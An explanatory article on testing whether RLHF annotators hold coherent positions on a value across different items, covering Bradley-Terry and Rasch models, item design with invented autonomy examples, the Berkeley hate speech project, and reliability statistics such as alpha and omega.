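# Testing whether human annotators hold coherent positions on a value across different items

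## What does a cross-item consistency test ask of an annotator?

AI developers pay or recruit annotators to rate or compare the outputs of AI systems, and treat their answers as a guide to what people value. In a cross-item consistency test, one annotator judges several different items that all bear on the same value, such as how much weight an assistant should give to a user's autonomy. The tester then checks whether her answers fit a single position on that value. An annotator can fail even if she works carefully and never changes her mind about any one item.

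### How labels train a model

A language model that has only learned to predict text will reproduce whatever its training data contained, including harmful material. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes its stages. Developers first train the model on good answers written by people. The model then produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and annotators say which they prefer, since comparing answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a score that predicts what people would pick. Finally, developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

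In one example, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source. The annotator's preference for the second answer is a preference label. Some projects instead collect ratings on a numerical scale. These are easy to average, but annotators use the scale differently, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. It adds that companies usually repeat the process, collecting more labels and updating the reward model.

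Reward models commonly rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each is equally likely to be chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training fits the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, summing over all the comparisons. The formula doesn't include who made each choice, so ten labels from one person count the same as ten labels from ten people. In this basic form, the procedure therefore cannot detect whether one person's labels are consistent with each other.

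### What a label is supposed to report

Liu and colleagues describe a label as the outcome of a comparison that reflects "an underlying latent utility". On this view, the annotator already has a preference, and her answer reveals it with some error. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, a 2026 position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues identify three assumptions in this view: that each person has a preference between the responses, that the labelling task captures it, and that pooling the labels recovers the truth when annotators disagree. Other researchers had already challenged the third, arguing that people with different values will legitimately disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues challenge the first two.

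They consider it reasonable to treat labels as slightly noisy preferences when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, already hold lasting views about it, and work with an interface that doesn't distort those views. They expect these assumptions to fail more often with novel scenarios and contested values. For example, many people will never have considered how a chatbot should answer someone who wants to stop taking a prescribed medicine, but they still have to give an answer in the labelling task.

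Some projects don't want the annotator's own values at all. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgements to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about a fact or about what their community thinks, or have some authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. In the first role, an annotator should answer as she thinks the designers would. A cross-item test could still be useful there, but it would measure her grasp of the designers' policy, and a bad result might be the fault of the instructions.

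### Four consistency tests

A single answer can't show whether it reflects a preference, so Ghafouri and colleagues propose collecting several answers from the same person and checking their consistency in four ways.

In the simplest test, annotators judge the same item again later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and the researchers counted how often each person preferred the same answer. Choices of "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. Someone choosing at random between two options will match their earlier answer about half the time, so Ghafouri and colleagues regard agreement near 50% as a sign that the annotator has no opinion to report.

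A tester can also reword the same request. They would treat "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent, but not "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?", because the last question adds completeness as a criterion. In the third test, the annotator sees the same two answers in the opposite order. An annotator who keeps choosing whichever answer comes first may be satisficing, survey researchers' term for settling on the first acceptable option to get through the task.

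All three of these tests keep the substance fixed and change the circumstances, so consistency is easy to define. A consistent annotator gives the same answer each time or, on a 100-point scale, an answer within some tolerance, such as 15 points. The cross-item test changes the substance. Ghafouri and colleagues score it as a correlation between a person's answers to different items on one value dimension, which is a single scale of evaluation on which people can differ. The answers a consistent annotator should give depend on the items and on where she stands on that dimension.

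An invented example shows the difference. Four users each want help with something that puts only themselves at risk. For each user, the annotator chooses between an answer that helps and adds a short warning and an answer that declines and urges the user to reconsider. The rows are ordered from the mildest risk to the most serious.

| The user wants to... | Ruth | Tom | Ines | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
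| sleep four hours a night for a week to finish a thesis | decline | help | help | decline |
| drink only water for three days | help | help | help | decline |
| climb a mountain alone in winter | decline | decline | help | decline |
| stop taking a prescribed blood thinner | help | decline | help | decline |

Suppose Ruth gives the same four answers when she sees the items again a week later, when the tester rewords the requests, and when the tester swaps the order of the two answer options. She has passed the first three tests, but no single weight on autonomy explains why she would have the assistant turn away the tired student and help the patient.

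Four two-way choices allow sixteen patterns of answers. Only five of them fit one dividing line between acceptable and unacceptable risk: help with none, with the mildest, with the two mildest, with the three mildest, or with all. Ruth's pattern isn't among them. (Someone answering at random would land on one of the five about 31% of the time, so a pass on four items isn't worth much.)

The verdict on Ruth also depends on how the tester ordered the rows, and Ruth might rank the risks differently. She might also have settled opinions about sleep, fasting, mountains and medicine that have little to do with autonomy. In that case she isn't confused, and the tester was wrong to treat her four answers as measures of a single value.

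### Coherent answers need not be equal

Tom and Ruth each accept two risks and reject two, but Tom's answers fit a single position because he accepts the milder risks and rejects the more serious ones. If he had given the same answer all four times, his position would have been different but no more coherent. The test therefore can't simply reward people for rating every item the same.

Ghafouri and colleagues apply this reasoning to pairs of prompts on the same theme where one seemed clearly worse. In one pair, the first prompt asks what makes children under 12 trust someone online, and the second asks the same about 14-to-16-year-olds. Younger children are more vulnerable, so a coherent annotator should rate the first prompt as more harmful. In another pair, both prompts request a story about children tormenting a stray cat, but one also asks for a description of the animal's injuries and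 decline. One annotator rated the milder request 100 for harm and the graphic one 6. The researchers conclude that no coherent set of values could produce those ratings, though they allow that the annotator may have misread the scale.

That conclusion seems right for the cat. It is less secure for a pair about household objects that people use to injure themselves. One version adds that the user wants to avoid the risks, and Ghafouri and colleagues expect annotators to rate it as less harmful. An annotator who thinks people often add such a phrase as a pretext could sensibly rate it as more harmful, and she would look incoherent only because the tester hadn't thought of her reason. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could dispute the expected orderings, and that a single researcher decided them.

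### Four kinds of response

If an annotator's answers are inconsistent across items, the next question is what kind of responses they were. Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four kinds, drawing on decades of survey research and psychology.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that on many policy issues, many people's answers barely predicted their later answers to the same question. Among preference labels, Ghafouri and colleagues point to an annotator who rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the greeting "Hello" on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100. These ratings are hard to explain by any preference. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude such labels or give them less weight.

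A constructed preference is a judgement that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, a chatbot was asked whether Kanye is a good role model and replied that it had no strong opinion. One annotator rated this reply twice, once at 87 and once at 54. The reply can seem balanced or evasive, and the annotator may have noticed a different quality each time. Ghafouri and colleagues see some signal in such labels and think effort should go into asking better questions.

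Measurement artifacts come from the labelling process. One annotator rated a chatbot response that just repeated the user's words 47 on one occasion and 1 on another, presumably because they hadn't read it properly the first time. This category also includes differences of interpretation. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, they will seem to disagree about values when they are only using the word differently. The remedy is to fix the instructions or screen the annotators.

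That leaves genuine preferences, which persist over time, hold up when the question is reworded, predict what people do, and correlate with the person's related attitudes. The cross-item test checks for the last of these properties. A genuine preference can still vary between ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues call such a preference "uncrystallized." One annotator gave 63 and then 85 to a chatbot that had agreed with a political statement about insurrection, and the researchers interpreted the moderate gap as ambivalence about something the annotator did care about.

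Three of the tests lead fairly directly to a diagnosis. Poor consistency over time suggests non-attitudes, poor consistency across wordings suggests constructed preferences, and sensitivity to order suggests satisficing or a failure to carry out the task. Low cross-item consistency is harder to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues take it to suggest that the annotator has no coherent position on the value, "even if individual responses are temporally stable". They offer two explanations, non-attitudes or genuine but uncrystallized values, and propose distinguishing them by the type of content and the size of the scores.

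Neither explanation fits Ruth, because her answers don't change. In the framework, the sign of a non-attitude is an answer that changes when the question is repeated, and uncrystallized values are real but unstable attitudes. The other three tests can't catch an annotator who is stable but incoherent. Better explanations for such an annotator are that she has separate opinions about separate items, or that the items don't share a dimension. The framework has no clear place for either. Its procedure for classifying responses doesn't use the cross-item test, although its advice to practitioners includes the test in the middle of three levels of checking, alongside reworded items.

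They regard consistency as necessary for a valid label but not sufficient, so passing would not show that a label is valid either. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" could pass all four tests while measuring something other than what the developer wanted.

### Coherence within a person and agreement between people

A cross-item consistency test compares one annotator's answers across different items. Annotation projects more often report inter-annotator agreement, which compares different people's labels on the same items. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) gives the standard distinction: agreement between annotators measures whether a result is reproducible, while an annotator's agreement with herself measures whether it is stable. Self-agreement also concerns one person, but it compares her labels on repeated items.

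Consistency across items and agreement between annotators can each occur without the other. Ines would help all four users and Paul would help none, so they disagree on every item even though each has a coherent position. If a colleague made exactly the same choices as Ruth, perhaps because both pick whichever answer is longer, the two would agree on every item, but neither would have a coherent position on autonomy.

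Real annotators can likewise be more consistent with themselves than with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. The correlations between annotators were 0.69 for judgements of form, but 0.47 for overall judgements and 0.45 for meaning. Someone who saw only the lower correlations might have blamed careless work. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) rejects that inference in general, arguing that people may label differently because more than one view is plausible, and that the variation is worth keeping.

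How much annotators should agree with each other depends on their role. Coyne argues that agreement is a sensible check when they are all tracking the same standard, whether the designers' policy or a matter of fact, but not when they represent a divided population. Each annotator can be coherent without sharing a standard with the others, so a project could test for coherence in both cases.

*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that scores each annotator by a weighted mix of the two familiar measures, agreement with other annotators and agreement with their own earlier labels on repeated items. Ruth and her like-minded colleague, as a pair, would get full marks on both measures, while Ines and Paul would lose marks for disagreeing with each other.

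## How are different items written to tap the same value?

Ruth's answers count as incoherent only if the items on sleep, fasting, mountains and medicine all bear on the same value, which depends on how the tester chose and worded them. Survey researchers have studied problems like this for decades. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that AI developers should use that research because labelling much resembles filling in a web survey.

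The Measuring Hate Speech project at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to build an annotation task this way. *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) describes how annotators answered ten questions about each social media comment, covering aspects such as insult, dehumanisation and violence. The questions sit at different points on one scale, which runs from supportive speech to calls for genocide. Although the project studied social media comments, most of the design steps also apply to judging AI outputs.

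### Defining the value

The word "autonomy" is too broad to write items from, because it could cover a user's privacy, her political freedom or her wish not to be lectured. A usable definition would be how far an assistant should help an adult who understands a risk to her own welfare and has decided to take it. This leaves out children, people who have misunderstood the danger or are too ill to weigh it, and risks to anyone else. It also leaves out the law and the tone of the reply. Annotators will care about both, so the tester has to keep legality and tone from deciding their answers.

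The tester should also describe what different positions look like. At the low end, an annotator wants the assistant to decline even when the worst likely outcome is a bad week, and at the high end, she wants it to help even when the user might die. Kennedy and colleagues described eight levels of this sort for hate speech and picked ten real comments as examples of each. They used comments that seemed ambiguous to sharpen the definitions. They defined hate speech as targeting a group such as a religion or nationality, so annotators who saw no such group in a comment skipped most of the remaining survey questions.

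The ratings later put the levels in the expected order, but hostile comments scored close to dehumanising ones, and violent comments close to genocidal ones. A scale can easily have more levels than annotators can tell apart, and the researchers considered merging each pair.

### Eight items on one value

Next, the tester lists situations where the value could affect a judgement. Adults take risks with their sleep, diet, money, sport and medical care. Items should come from several of these areas, because consistent answers to eight items about medicines might only reflect how much the annotator trusts doctors.

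The invented set below keeps Ruth's four users and adds four more. In half the items, the annotator rates a single reply from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (ideal). In the other half, she chooses between a reply that helps, with a short warning, and one that declines. The keying column gives the answer that favours the user's choice.

| The user wants to... | Format | Location | Keying | Competing consideration |
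|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleep four hours a night for a week to finish a thesis | rate a helpful reply | −3.5 | high rating | none |
| put half her savings into a friend's café | choose a reply | −2.5 | first reply | style: the helpful reply is warmer (favours helping) |
| drink only water for three days | choose a reply | −1.5 | second reply | style: the refusal is warmer (favours declining) |
| give a kidney to a stranger | rate a refusal | −0.5 | low rating | other people: the stranger benefits (favours helping) |
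| climb a mountain alone in winter | rate a refusal | 0.5 | low rating | other people: rescuers may get hurt (favours declining) |
| swim in a flooded quarry | choose a reply | 1.5 | first reply | legality: the law bans swimming there (favours declining) |
| leave hospital before treatment ends | choose a reply | 2.5 | second reply | legality: the law protects her right to leave (favours helping) |
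| stop taking a prescribed blood thinner | rate a helpful reply | 3.5 | high rating | none |

### Spreading the items from easy to hard

An item's location is the point on the value dimension at which it divides people who endorse it from people who don't. The Rasch model, a standard tool for building tests, makes this exact. It uses the same curve as the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{annotator favours the user's choice}) = \sigma(\theta - b)$$

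Here $\theta$ is the annotator's position and $b$ is the item's location. An annotator at 0.5 has an even chance of favouring the climber. She has a 73% chance of favouring the kidney donor, one unit easier, and a 27% chance of favouring the swimmer, one unit harder. The locations are the tester's guesses until a pilot group has answered the items.

A set needs items at both ends of the range. Ines would have the assistant help all four of the original users, which fits a strong respect for autonomy but also a habit of picking whichever reply is more helpful. An item hard enough that she would have the assistant decline would separate the two explanations. In the hate speech project, a random sample would have contained almost no severe material, because less than 1% of online comments count as hate speech. Kennedy and colleagues so over-sampled comments that a model had scored as likely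 to be hateful or supportive, and gave every annotator a batch that covered the whole range.

Their ten questions ended up with locations from −2.62, for the comment's general sentiment, to 3.11, for support of genocide. The order was consistent with what they had predicted, but the spacing was uneven. The questions about dehumanising and humiliating a group landed at 0.61 and 0.63, so they covered nearly the same ground, while no question fell between 0.86 and 2.22. (Most questions had several answer options, which spreads each one's coverage somewhat.)

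Spacing matters even more for detecting incoherence. Suppose an annotator's position lies midway between two items and she answers exactly as the Rasch model predicts. If the items are 1 unit apart, there is a 14% chance that she will decline the milder request and help with the more serious one. The chance falls to 7% at 2 units and about 1% at 4 units. A reversal between neighbouring items is therefore weak evidence of incoherence, but one between the café and the quarry is unlikely to occur by chance. Closely spaced items are still useful for estimating her position.

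### Balancing the competing considerations

Almost any realistic request raises more than one consideration. Moral dilemmas have the same problem, since changing who gets hurt usually changes something else. A tester can't remove all the extra considerations without making the items absurd, but she can make each one favour helping in some items and declining in others, at similar levels of risk. The table places the quarry and the hospital side by side for this reason.

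Suppose the tester had instead made the four most serious activities illegal and the four mildest legal. An annotator called Vera has no view about autonomy but thinks an assistant should never help anyone break the law. She would help the four users whose activities are legal and decline the other four. Her answers would fit one dividing line, and the tester would record a moderate position on autonomy that Vera doesn't hold. With the balanced set, no single line would fit her answers, because she would decline to help the swimmer but help everyone else, including two users taking greater risks.

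An unbalanced set can also make a coherent annotator look incoherent. If only the mildest request were illegal, someone who respected both autonomy and the law might decline it and help with the other seven. She would still break the pattern in a balanced set, but the tester could see that she does so when the law is at stake. With one item favouring each side, the tester could only suspect this, so a serious test would need several for each.

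Differences in knowledge can cause the same problem. An annotator who doesn't recognise a slur may rate a comment leniently without being tolerant of hate, so Kennedy and colleagues underlined known slurs and showed an explanation when the annotator moved the mouse over the word. Eckman and colleagues would probably doubt that many annotators used it, because they report that survey respondents often ignore such notes. They recommend putting definitions in the question itself.

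### Reversing some of the items

Some people tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Others choose the option in the same position every time, which is called straightlining. Eckman and colleagues report that straightlining is most common when questions in a series share the same answer options, as questions in labelling tasks often do.

Reverse-keyed items, on which someone who holds the value should give a low rating or answer "no", help expose both habits. In the example, the annotator rates a refusal to help the kidney donor and a refusal to help the climber. Before comparing the answers, the tester subtracts those two ratings from 6, so that a higher number always means more respect for the user's choice. An annotator who gives every reply a 4 would look consistent if all four rating items pointed the same way. With two of them reversed,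 her scores become 4, 2, 2 and 4, from the mildest risk to the most serious, and no single position predicts that pattern. For the paired replies, the tester guards against the same problem by putting the helpful reply first in two items and second in the other two.

Reversed items can be misleading, because disliking a refusal isn't quite the same as wanting the assistant to help. An annotator might give the refusal to the climber a 2 because it sounds preachy, while still thinking the assistant should have declined politely. The tester can reduce this problem by keeping the refusals courteous and by writing both a helpful reply and a refusal for a few requests, then showing them to different annotators. Reversing the reply is also safer than adding "not" to the question, since hurried readers can miss the word.

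The reversed items should, on average, be about as hard as the others. In the table, the two refusals are in the middle of the scale and the two helpful replies are at its ends, so each pair has an average location of zero. If both refusals had involved grave risks, the tester couldn't tell a dislike of refusals from a position on autonomy.

### Adding items on a second value

Even a well-balanced set may measure something broader than the tester intended. An annotator who thinks an assistant should always do as it's told would favour all eight users, whether they were risking their own welfare or someone else's. The format can also affect answers. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators judged tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The annotators applied both labels more often when the two questions appeared on separate screens.

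In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to detect both problems, which they called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree, and they should agree more than measures of different traits by the same method.

Here the second trait could be willingness to help users who endanger other people, for example by driving a van after a night without sleep. The tester writes some of these contrast items as ratings and some as paired replies, then gives both sets to a few hundred annotators. The invented figures below show how scores on the autonomy ratings might correlate with the other scores.

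| Autonomy ratings correlated with... | Items work | Rating habits dominate | Items measure something broader |
|---|---|---|---|
| autonomy pairs | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| ratings on risks to others | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pairs on risks to others | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

In the middle column, ratings correlate with other ratings regardless of topic, so they mostly reflect how generously people use the scale. In the last column, the autonomy items agree with each other, but only about as well as they agree with the contrast items, and a belief that the assistant should do as it's told would explain the answers just as well. The choice of second value therefore matters. Items about spelling would be easy to tell apart from items about autonomy, so finding that difference would rule out very little.

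The hate speech questions have no such contrast set. Kennedy and colleagues found that all ten correlated positively with one another, from 0.31 to 0.93. All ten concern hatefulness, so an annotator's general dislike of a comment could explain part of those correlations.

*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), a later account of the project, reports that questions close together on the scale correlated more strongly than distant ones. The questions on violence and genocide correlated strongly with each other but weakly with the rest. The researchers took this as evidence that the questions covered the intended spectrum, but it might equally mean that those two questions measure something separate, such as how dangerous a comment is. The correlations alone don't show which explanation is right, so a tester shouldn't expect the mildest and most serious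 items in a set to correlate as strongly as neighbouring ones.

### Asking annotators how they read the items

People can understand an item differently than its author intended. Eckman and colleagues divide answering a question into four steps: understanding it, recalling relevant information, using that information to form a judgement, and fitting the judgement to the available options. Survey teams look for failures at these steps through cognitive interviews, in which people answer draft questions and explain how they understood them. The teams often spend weeks or months revising the wording before a small trial run.

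In the example, an interviewer might learn that several people declined to help with the water fast because they suspected an eating disorder. They were picturing someone who couldn't choose freely, and the definition excludes such people. The tester would add a detail to the prompt to rule out a disorder. Another annotator might give the refusal to the kidney donor a low rating because it contained a medical error. In both cases the item needs changing, and the answers are weak evidence of the annotator's position. The interviewees should not take the final test, since explaining their answers may lead them to settle on a view.

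Interviews can also reveal an annotator who passes every consistency check because they always read "helpful" as "informative". Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews for this, along with tests for differential item functioning, which occurs when groups whose members hold the same position answer an item differently.

Sachdeva and colleagues list cognitive interviewing among possible improvements to future datasets. They found weak agreement between annotators on every hate speech question, especially on whether a comment attacked or defended a group and whether it treated the group as inferior. Those questions could be unusually subjective, or annotators could have read them differently, and interviews would help show which.

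### Similar text is not a shared value

Researchers can search an existing dataset for similar prompts instead of writing new ones, but the matches may not be equivalent. Software can convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings to find related prompts in PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts that people had rated for harm. They kept the seven pairs that scored at least 0.70 for similarity, on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. After reading the pairs, they judged only three to be equivalent. In each of the other four, one prompt was clearly more harmful.

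A related problem arose with PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations. Among the pairs selected because they were closely similar but had different scores, 135 had identical prompts. In 70 of those, the annotator had rated different responses, leaving only 65 pairs in which both the prompt and the response were identical.

Embeddings mostly capture a text's topic. "Help me climb this mountain alone in winter" and "Help me talk my brother out of climbing this mountain alone in winter" would probably score as very similar, but only the first tests whether the assistant should respect a user's risky choice. The café and blood thinner items both test this, although they share almost no vocabulary. Similarity search can still supply candidates, but someone has to check each one against the definition.

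A reworded item tests framing consistency instead. For example, "make a solo winter ascent" is the same request as "climb a mountain alone in winter". To tell a reworded item from a new one, the tester can ask whether someone with a steady position could reasonably answer the two differently. She could help the climber and decline to help the patient, because the patient's risk is greater, but she couldn't reasonably give different answers to the two wordings of the climbing request.

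### How many items are enough?

The answer depends on whether the tester wants to judge a population or one annotator. In the Rasch model, the uncertainty in a person's estimated position depends on how informative each item is for her:

$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

Here $p_i$ is her chance of favouring the user's choice on item $i$. An item contributes most, 0.25, when $p_i$ is 0.5, and almost nothing when her answer is almost certain. If the tester reduces each answer in the example to a yes or no, the eight items give someone in the middle of the scale a standard error of about 1. Her true position could then plausibly be anywhere in a range 4 units wide, more than half the distance from the sleep item to the blood thinner item. Halving the error would take about 32 items.

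Estimating a population's average position takes far fewer items per person than estimating one individual's position. If 400 annotators answered all eight items, and their true positions had a standard deviation of 1.5, the tester could estimate the average position to within about 0.2. That would still be roughly true if each person saw only four of the items, in rotation. But neither an average nor a good correlation between items across 400 people shows that any particular person is coherent, and dozens of them could be incoherent.

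More items also make it harder to pass by luck. With eight items, only nine of the 256 possible answer patterns fit a single dividing line, so someone choosing at random would pass 3.5% of the time, compared with 31% with four items. But a coherent annotator in the middle of the scale, answering exactly as the Rasch model predicts, would miss those nine patterns nearly half the time. Eight items are therefore enough to try out a design or study a group, but too few to reject an individual for one stray answer.

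Annotators in the hate speech project each had much more work to do. Each received 26 comments with up to ten questions per comment, and the median time to finish was 49 minutes. With that much data, Kennedy and colleagues reported a reliability of 0.94 for their estimates of how strict each annotator was, so most of the measured differences in strictness were real and not estimation error.

### Scoring comments and annotators on one scale

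The Berkeley researchers mainly wanted to score comments, but their method gives each annotator a position too. They used an extended Rasch model:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{option } k)}{P(\text{option } k-1)} = h - q - s - t_k$$

The left side is the log odds that an annotator, answering one question about one comment, picks option $k$ over the option just below it. On the right, $h$ is the comment's hatefulness, $q$ is the question's location, $s$ is the annotator's severity, and $t_k$ is the extra difficulty of reaching option $k$. Severity is how much it takes for an annotator to call a comment hateful, so a severe annotator flags fewer comments.

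For a yes-or-no question, $t_k$ drops out. The question "is this hate speech?" had a location of 0.86, and one of the example comments scored 1.51. Under the model, an annotator with a severity of 0 has about a 66% chance of calling that comment hate speech, and one with a severity of 1 has about a 41% chance. These two annotators can often disagree even when both fit the model. Kennedy and colleagues therefore wanted each annotator to interpret the questions consistently, so that a single severity figure would sum up how she rates, but they didn't require annotators to agree with each other.

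The researchers checked each annotator's consistency with a fit statistic, which compares how far the person's answers stray from the model's predictions with how far they should. Its expected value is 1, and higher values mean more erratic answers. Sachdeva and colleagues report that the project excluded annotators outside the range from 0.37 to 1.9, as well as those who finished too quickly, had extreme severity or failed other checks. Of 11,143 annotators, 8,472 remained.

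Two features limit what this can show about values. Annotators answered all ten questions about a comment together, so one strong reaction could affect every answer. Consistency across different comments is therefore a better test of coherence. Severity also reflects both an annotator's attitudes and how she uses the response scale. She may flag little because she tolerates harsh speech, or because she reserves "strongly agree" for extreme cases.

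Using a single severity figure also assumes that readiness to see hate is one position. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) instead fits a separate Rasch model to the posts that mention each of eight social groups, so every annotator has eight scores for her tendency to label posts as hateful. Someone who is quick to see hate against one group and slow to see it against another would get quite different scores for those two groups, and a single figure would average away the difference. The right analysis depends on the definition the tester started with.

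More recent work has reused the Berkeley material. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) reanalyses 44,813 of its annotation records. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, put the same ten questions to nine language models. The models ranked the comments much as people had (a correlation of 0.92), but the gaps between the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much wider, and the general hate speech question was easier to endorse relative to the others. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly less likely to rate comments as hateful.

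They also found that models could agree with each other even when the rating scale was faulty. The models agreed well about violence, but their use of the five answer options didn't follow the intended order from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Sachdeva and Boudol advise developers to define what they want to measure, write items that span it, test the items on a pool of raters and revise them before relying on the scores.

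The results show that a location depends on who is answering as well as on the wording, though they don't show how much locations vary between groups of people, because the raters were models. The tester should therefore find out how annotators like Ruth rank the eight risks before calling her incoherent. If most of them consider the quarry safer than the mountain, the order in the table is wrong.

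## How is agreement across items calculated?

The tester first reverses the ratings of refusals and puts the answers in a table, with a row for each annotator and a column for each item. Most standard statistics compare columns to show whether the items have something in common across a group of annotators, which is useful for checking the items. Judging whether one annotator is coherent requires a statistic computed from that annotator's row.

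### Correlations between items

The simplest statistic is the correlation between two columns:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_a (x_{ai}-\bar{x}_i)(x_{aj}-\bar{x}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_a (x_{ai}-\bar{x}_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_a (x_{aj}-\bar{x}_j)^2}}$$

Here $x_{ai}$ is annotator $a$'s answer to item $i$, and $\bar{x}_i$ is the average answer to that item. The correlation is high when annotators who are more willing than average to help on one item are also more willing than average on the other. The formula subtracts each item's average, so the correlation isn't affected by nearly everyone being more willing to help the tired student than the patient. Eight items form 28 pairs, and the tester can summarise them by their mean correlation.

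Yes-or-no items that measure the same value can look almost unrelated if they are far apart on the scale. Suppose 90% of annotators would have the assistant help the student, 10% would have it help the patient, and everyone in the second group is also in the first. Every annotator's answers fit a single position, yet the correlation between the two items is only 0.11, because most people who would help the student wouldn't help the patient. Rating scales reduce this effect but don't remove it, so it may account for some of the weak correlations that Sachdeva and colleagues found between distant hate speech questions.

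### Cronbach's alpha

Cronbach's alpha summarises the whole table in one number. It estimates the reliability of the annotators' total scores, which is the share of the variation in those scores that comes from real differences between people. Widaman and Revelle (2022), in *Thinking thrice about sum scores*, give the formula:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_Y^2}\right)$$

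There are $k$ items, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$, and $\sigma_Y^2$ is the variance of the total score. If the items were unrelated, the total's variance would equal the sum of the item variances and alpha would be zero. The more the items rise and fall together, the closer alpha gets to 1. When all the items have the same variance, alpha depends only on their number and their mean correlation $\bar{r}$:

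$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1+(k-1)\bar{r}}$$

Alpha rises with the number of items even when annotators are no more coherent. With a mean correlation of 0.30 between items, alpha is 0.68 for 5 items, 0.77 for 8 and 0.90 for 20. Total scores become more reliable because errors on individual items tend to cancel out over a longer test. With 20 items, even a mean correlation of 0.10 gives an alpha of 0.69, close to the 0.70 that many researchers treat as acceptable.

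A high alpha also does not show that the items measure one thing, as Widaman and Revelle stress. Suppose the five items about the body (sleep, fasting, the kidney, the hospital and the blood thinner) correlate with each other at 0.60, and so do the café, mountain and quarry items, but the correlations between the two groups are only 0.04. These annotators would have two almost unrelated positions, perhaps one on health and one on money and adventure. Yet the mean correlation would still be 0.30 and alpha would still be 0.77, the same as if all eight items correlated equally.

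### Factor analysis and omega

Factor analysis can distinguish those two cases. The method estimates a small number of underlying scores, called factors, that would reproduce the correlations between the items. The tester can estimate the number of factors from the eigenvalues of the table of correlations. Each eigenvalue is the variation that one underlying component accounts for, in units of a single item's variation, so the eigenvalues of eight items add up to 8. When all eight items correlate at 0.30, the largest eigenvalue is 3.1 and the other seven are 0.7 each, which suggests one factor. In the split case, the two largest are 3.4 and 2.2 and the other six are 0.4 each, which suggests two factors.

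If one factor seems to be enough, the tester fits a one-factor model:

$$x_{ai} = \nu_i + \lambda_i T_a + \varepsilon_{ai}$$

$T_a$ is the annotator's position, on a scale where positions have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The item's average is $\nu_i$, and its loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly answers to it depend on the position. The remainder, $\varepsilon_{ai}$, has variance $\psi_i$. It mixes noise with item-specific views, which the tester can only separate by repeating some questions. Omega estimates reliability from this model:

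$$\omega = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2 + \sum_i \psi_i}$$

Alpha and omega match if one factor fits and every item has the same loading. If the loadings differ, alpha is too low, and *A Review of Key Likert Scale Development Advances* notes that the gap is often small but grows when a scale has few items. For example, if four items have loadings of 0.8 and four have loadings of 0.3 (with every item's variance set to 1), omega is 0.79 and alpha is 0.77. For three items with loadings of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, omega is 0.61 and alpha is 0.55. Omega's accuracy depends on how well the one-factor model fits. *Overestimation of Internal Consistency by Coefficient Omega* describes a kind of data for which omega is too high.

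### When annotators share a position

All of these measures depend on annotators differing from each other. Suppose each rating is the sum of the annotator's position, an adjustment for the item and a random error with a variance of 1. If the annotators' positions also have a variance of 1, any two items correlate at 0.50, and eight items have an alpha of 0.89.

Now suppose a project recruits from a single profession and trains everyone on the same guidelines, so the variance of their positions falls to 0.05. The correlation drops to 0.05 and alpha to 0.29, although each annotator's answers follow her position as closely as before. If everyone held the same position, the expected correlation would be zero. A low alpha can therefore mean that the annotators are incoherent or that they agree with each other.

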